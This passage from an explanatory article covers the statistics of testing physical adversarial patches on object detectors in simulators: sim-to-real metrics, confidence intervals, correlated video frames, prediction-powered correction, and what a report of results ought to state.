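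|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Attack 2 | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Attack 3 | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Attack 4 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| SRCC | | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.10 |

Each simulator swaps one neighbouring pair, so their rank correlations are equal. Simulator C swaps attacks 1 and 2, which differ by 5 points in reality, and its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.025. Simulator D swaps attacks 3 and 4, which differ by 20 points, and its MMRV is four times as high. A researcher choosing an attack to print would do better with C. But C overestimates every success rate by 25 to 40 points, an error that neither SRCC nor MMRV measures.

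#### A good correlation may apply to only one score

Robotics researchers still use these measures. *SimFoundry* (2026), for example, reports both Pearson correlation and MMRV. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, shows that the correlation can depend on which outcome is scored. It compared three control programs in four settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real attempts for each combination. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task completion but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of accident happened in both, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, but their frequency in simulation did not predict their frequency in reality.

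Some of this may be noise, since 30 attempts give only a rough estimate of a violation rate, and a correlation is unstable if the true rates are similar. Still, the result is a reason for caution in adversarial testing, which is mainly concerned with failures. A simulator that ranks detectors correctly on ordinary streets may misrank them under attack.

Nobody appears to have published an SRCC or MMRV for physical adversarial examples. Hingun and colleagues came close by comparing rankings on two benchmarks, but both used digital patches. The R-PGA study tested camouflages both in CARLA and on a model car, but most of the CARLA ranking can't be determined with confidence from its tables. To calculate either measure properly, a team would have to print perhaps ten patterns of clearly different strength and test each in the same real and simulated conditions.

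### How many physical trials are enough

Suppose a printed pattern succeeds in 14 of 20 independent trials. The observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. A simulated rate of 80% lies inside it, so these trials can't show that the simulator is wrong. They can't show that it is right either, because a simulator that predicted 50% would pass the same test. If the true rate were 70%, a researcher would need about 140 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 80%.

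The published samples are often smaller. On the Californian track, five of eight runs were unsafe, which gives an interval of 31% to 86% even if we assume the runs were independent.

#### Frames of a video are not separate trials

A ten-second video has about 300 frames, but successive frames are nearly identical and tend to give the same result. In 53 of the 80 recordings that Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero made with a patch, the 500 frames gave either 0 or 500 detections, so for most purposes each of those recordings is a single trial.

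If there are k videos of m frames, and ρ is the correlation between results within a video, the frames are worth roughly

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Ten videos of 300 frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 11 trials. If the attack succeeds in 70% of the 3,000 frames, treating every frame as independent gives an interval of 68% to 72%. With 11 trials, it is 41% to 89%. Filming from new positions on different days adds much more information than filming for longer. If all the videos show the same printed sheet, they also leave open whether a second print would work as well.

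#### Combining a few photographs with many renders

Matched pairs can make a small physical sample go further. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots with a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses the pairs to correct the simulator's average:

estimate = simulated rate over many trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

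Suppose simulators A and B each give a success rate of 80% in 1,000 further renders. In the 20 pairs, the real rate is 10 points lower than the simulated one, so the corrected estimate is 70% for both. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin is 13 points either way for A and 31 for B, compared with 20 for the photographs alone. A's renders improve the estimate because they usually agree with the matching photograph, while B's make it worse.

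The researchers have to choose the physical trials at random from the full set of conditions, because a correction based only on close, daylight views may be wrong for the rest. With so few pairs, they also need a more careful interval than this rough one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes such an interval for robot tests in simulated scenes built with 3D Gaussian splatting, so a similar approach should be possible for patches in reconstructed streets.

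### What to report

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) complains that physical tests often present isolated successes, which hide how limited a patch is in practice. The same can happen with a few striking pictures from a simulator. A useful report of a simulated attack would state:

- **The design of the pattern.** This includes the renderer, the victim model, the limit on colour changes, and the number of patterns that the researchers tried before choosing one.
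- **The test software.** Readers need the version and settings of the simulator, the way the pattern got into the image, and whether the design stage used the same renderer.
- **The victim model.** The report should give the exact weights and any retraining on synthetic images, along with the model's accuracy on unaltered objects in both renders and photographs.
- **The conditions.** The researchers should list the distances, angles, lighting, weather and camera paths, explain how they chose them, and give separate results for conditions that they didn't use in the design.
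- **The controls.** Results for the unaltered object and for random textures should come from the same frames as the attack.
- **The score.** The definition should cover frames in which the detector already missed the object, and explain how the researchers combined frames into one result. If the claim concerns a vehicle or a robot, the report also needs its behaviour in a closed loop.
- **The number of independent trials.** This should appear with an interval, along with any trials that the researchers excluded.
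- **The physical evidence.** Matched pairs, agreement per trial and the order of several attacks are the most useful. If nobody built the object, the report should say so in its abstract and limit its claim to the simulator: "the pattern hid this car from this detector in 80% of our CARLA images", for example, instead of "the pattern hides cars".
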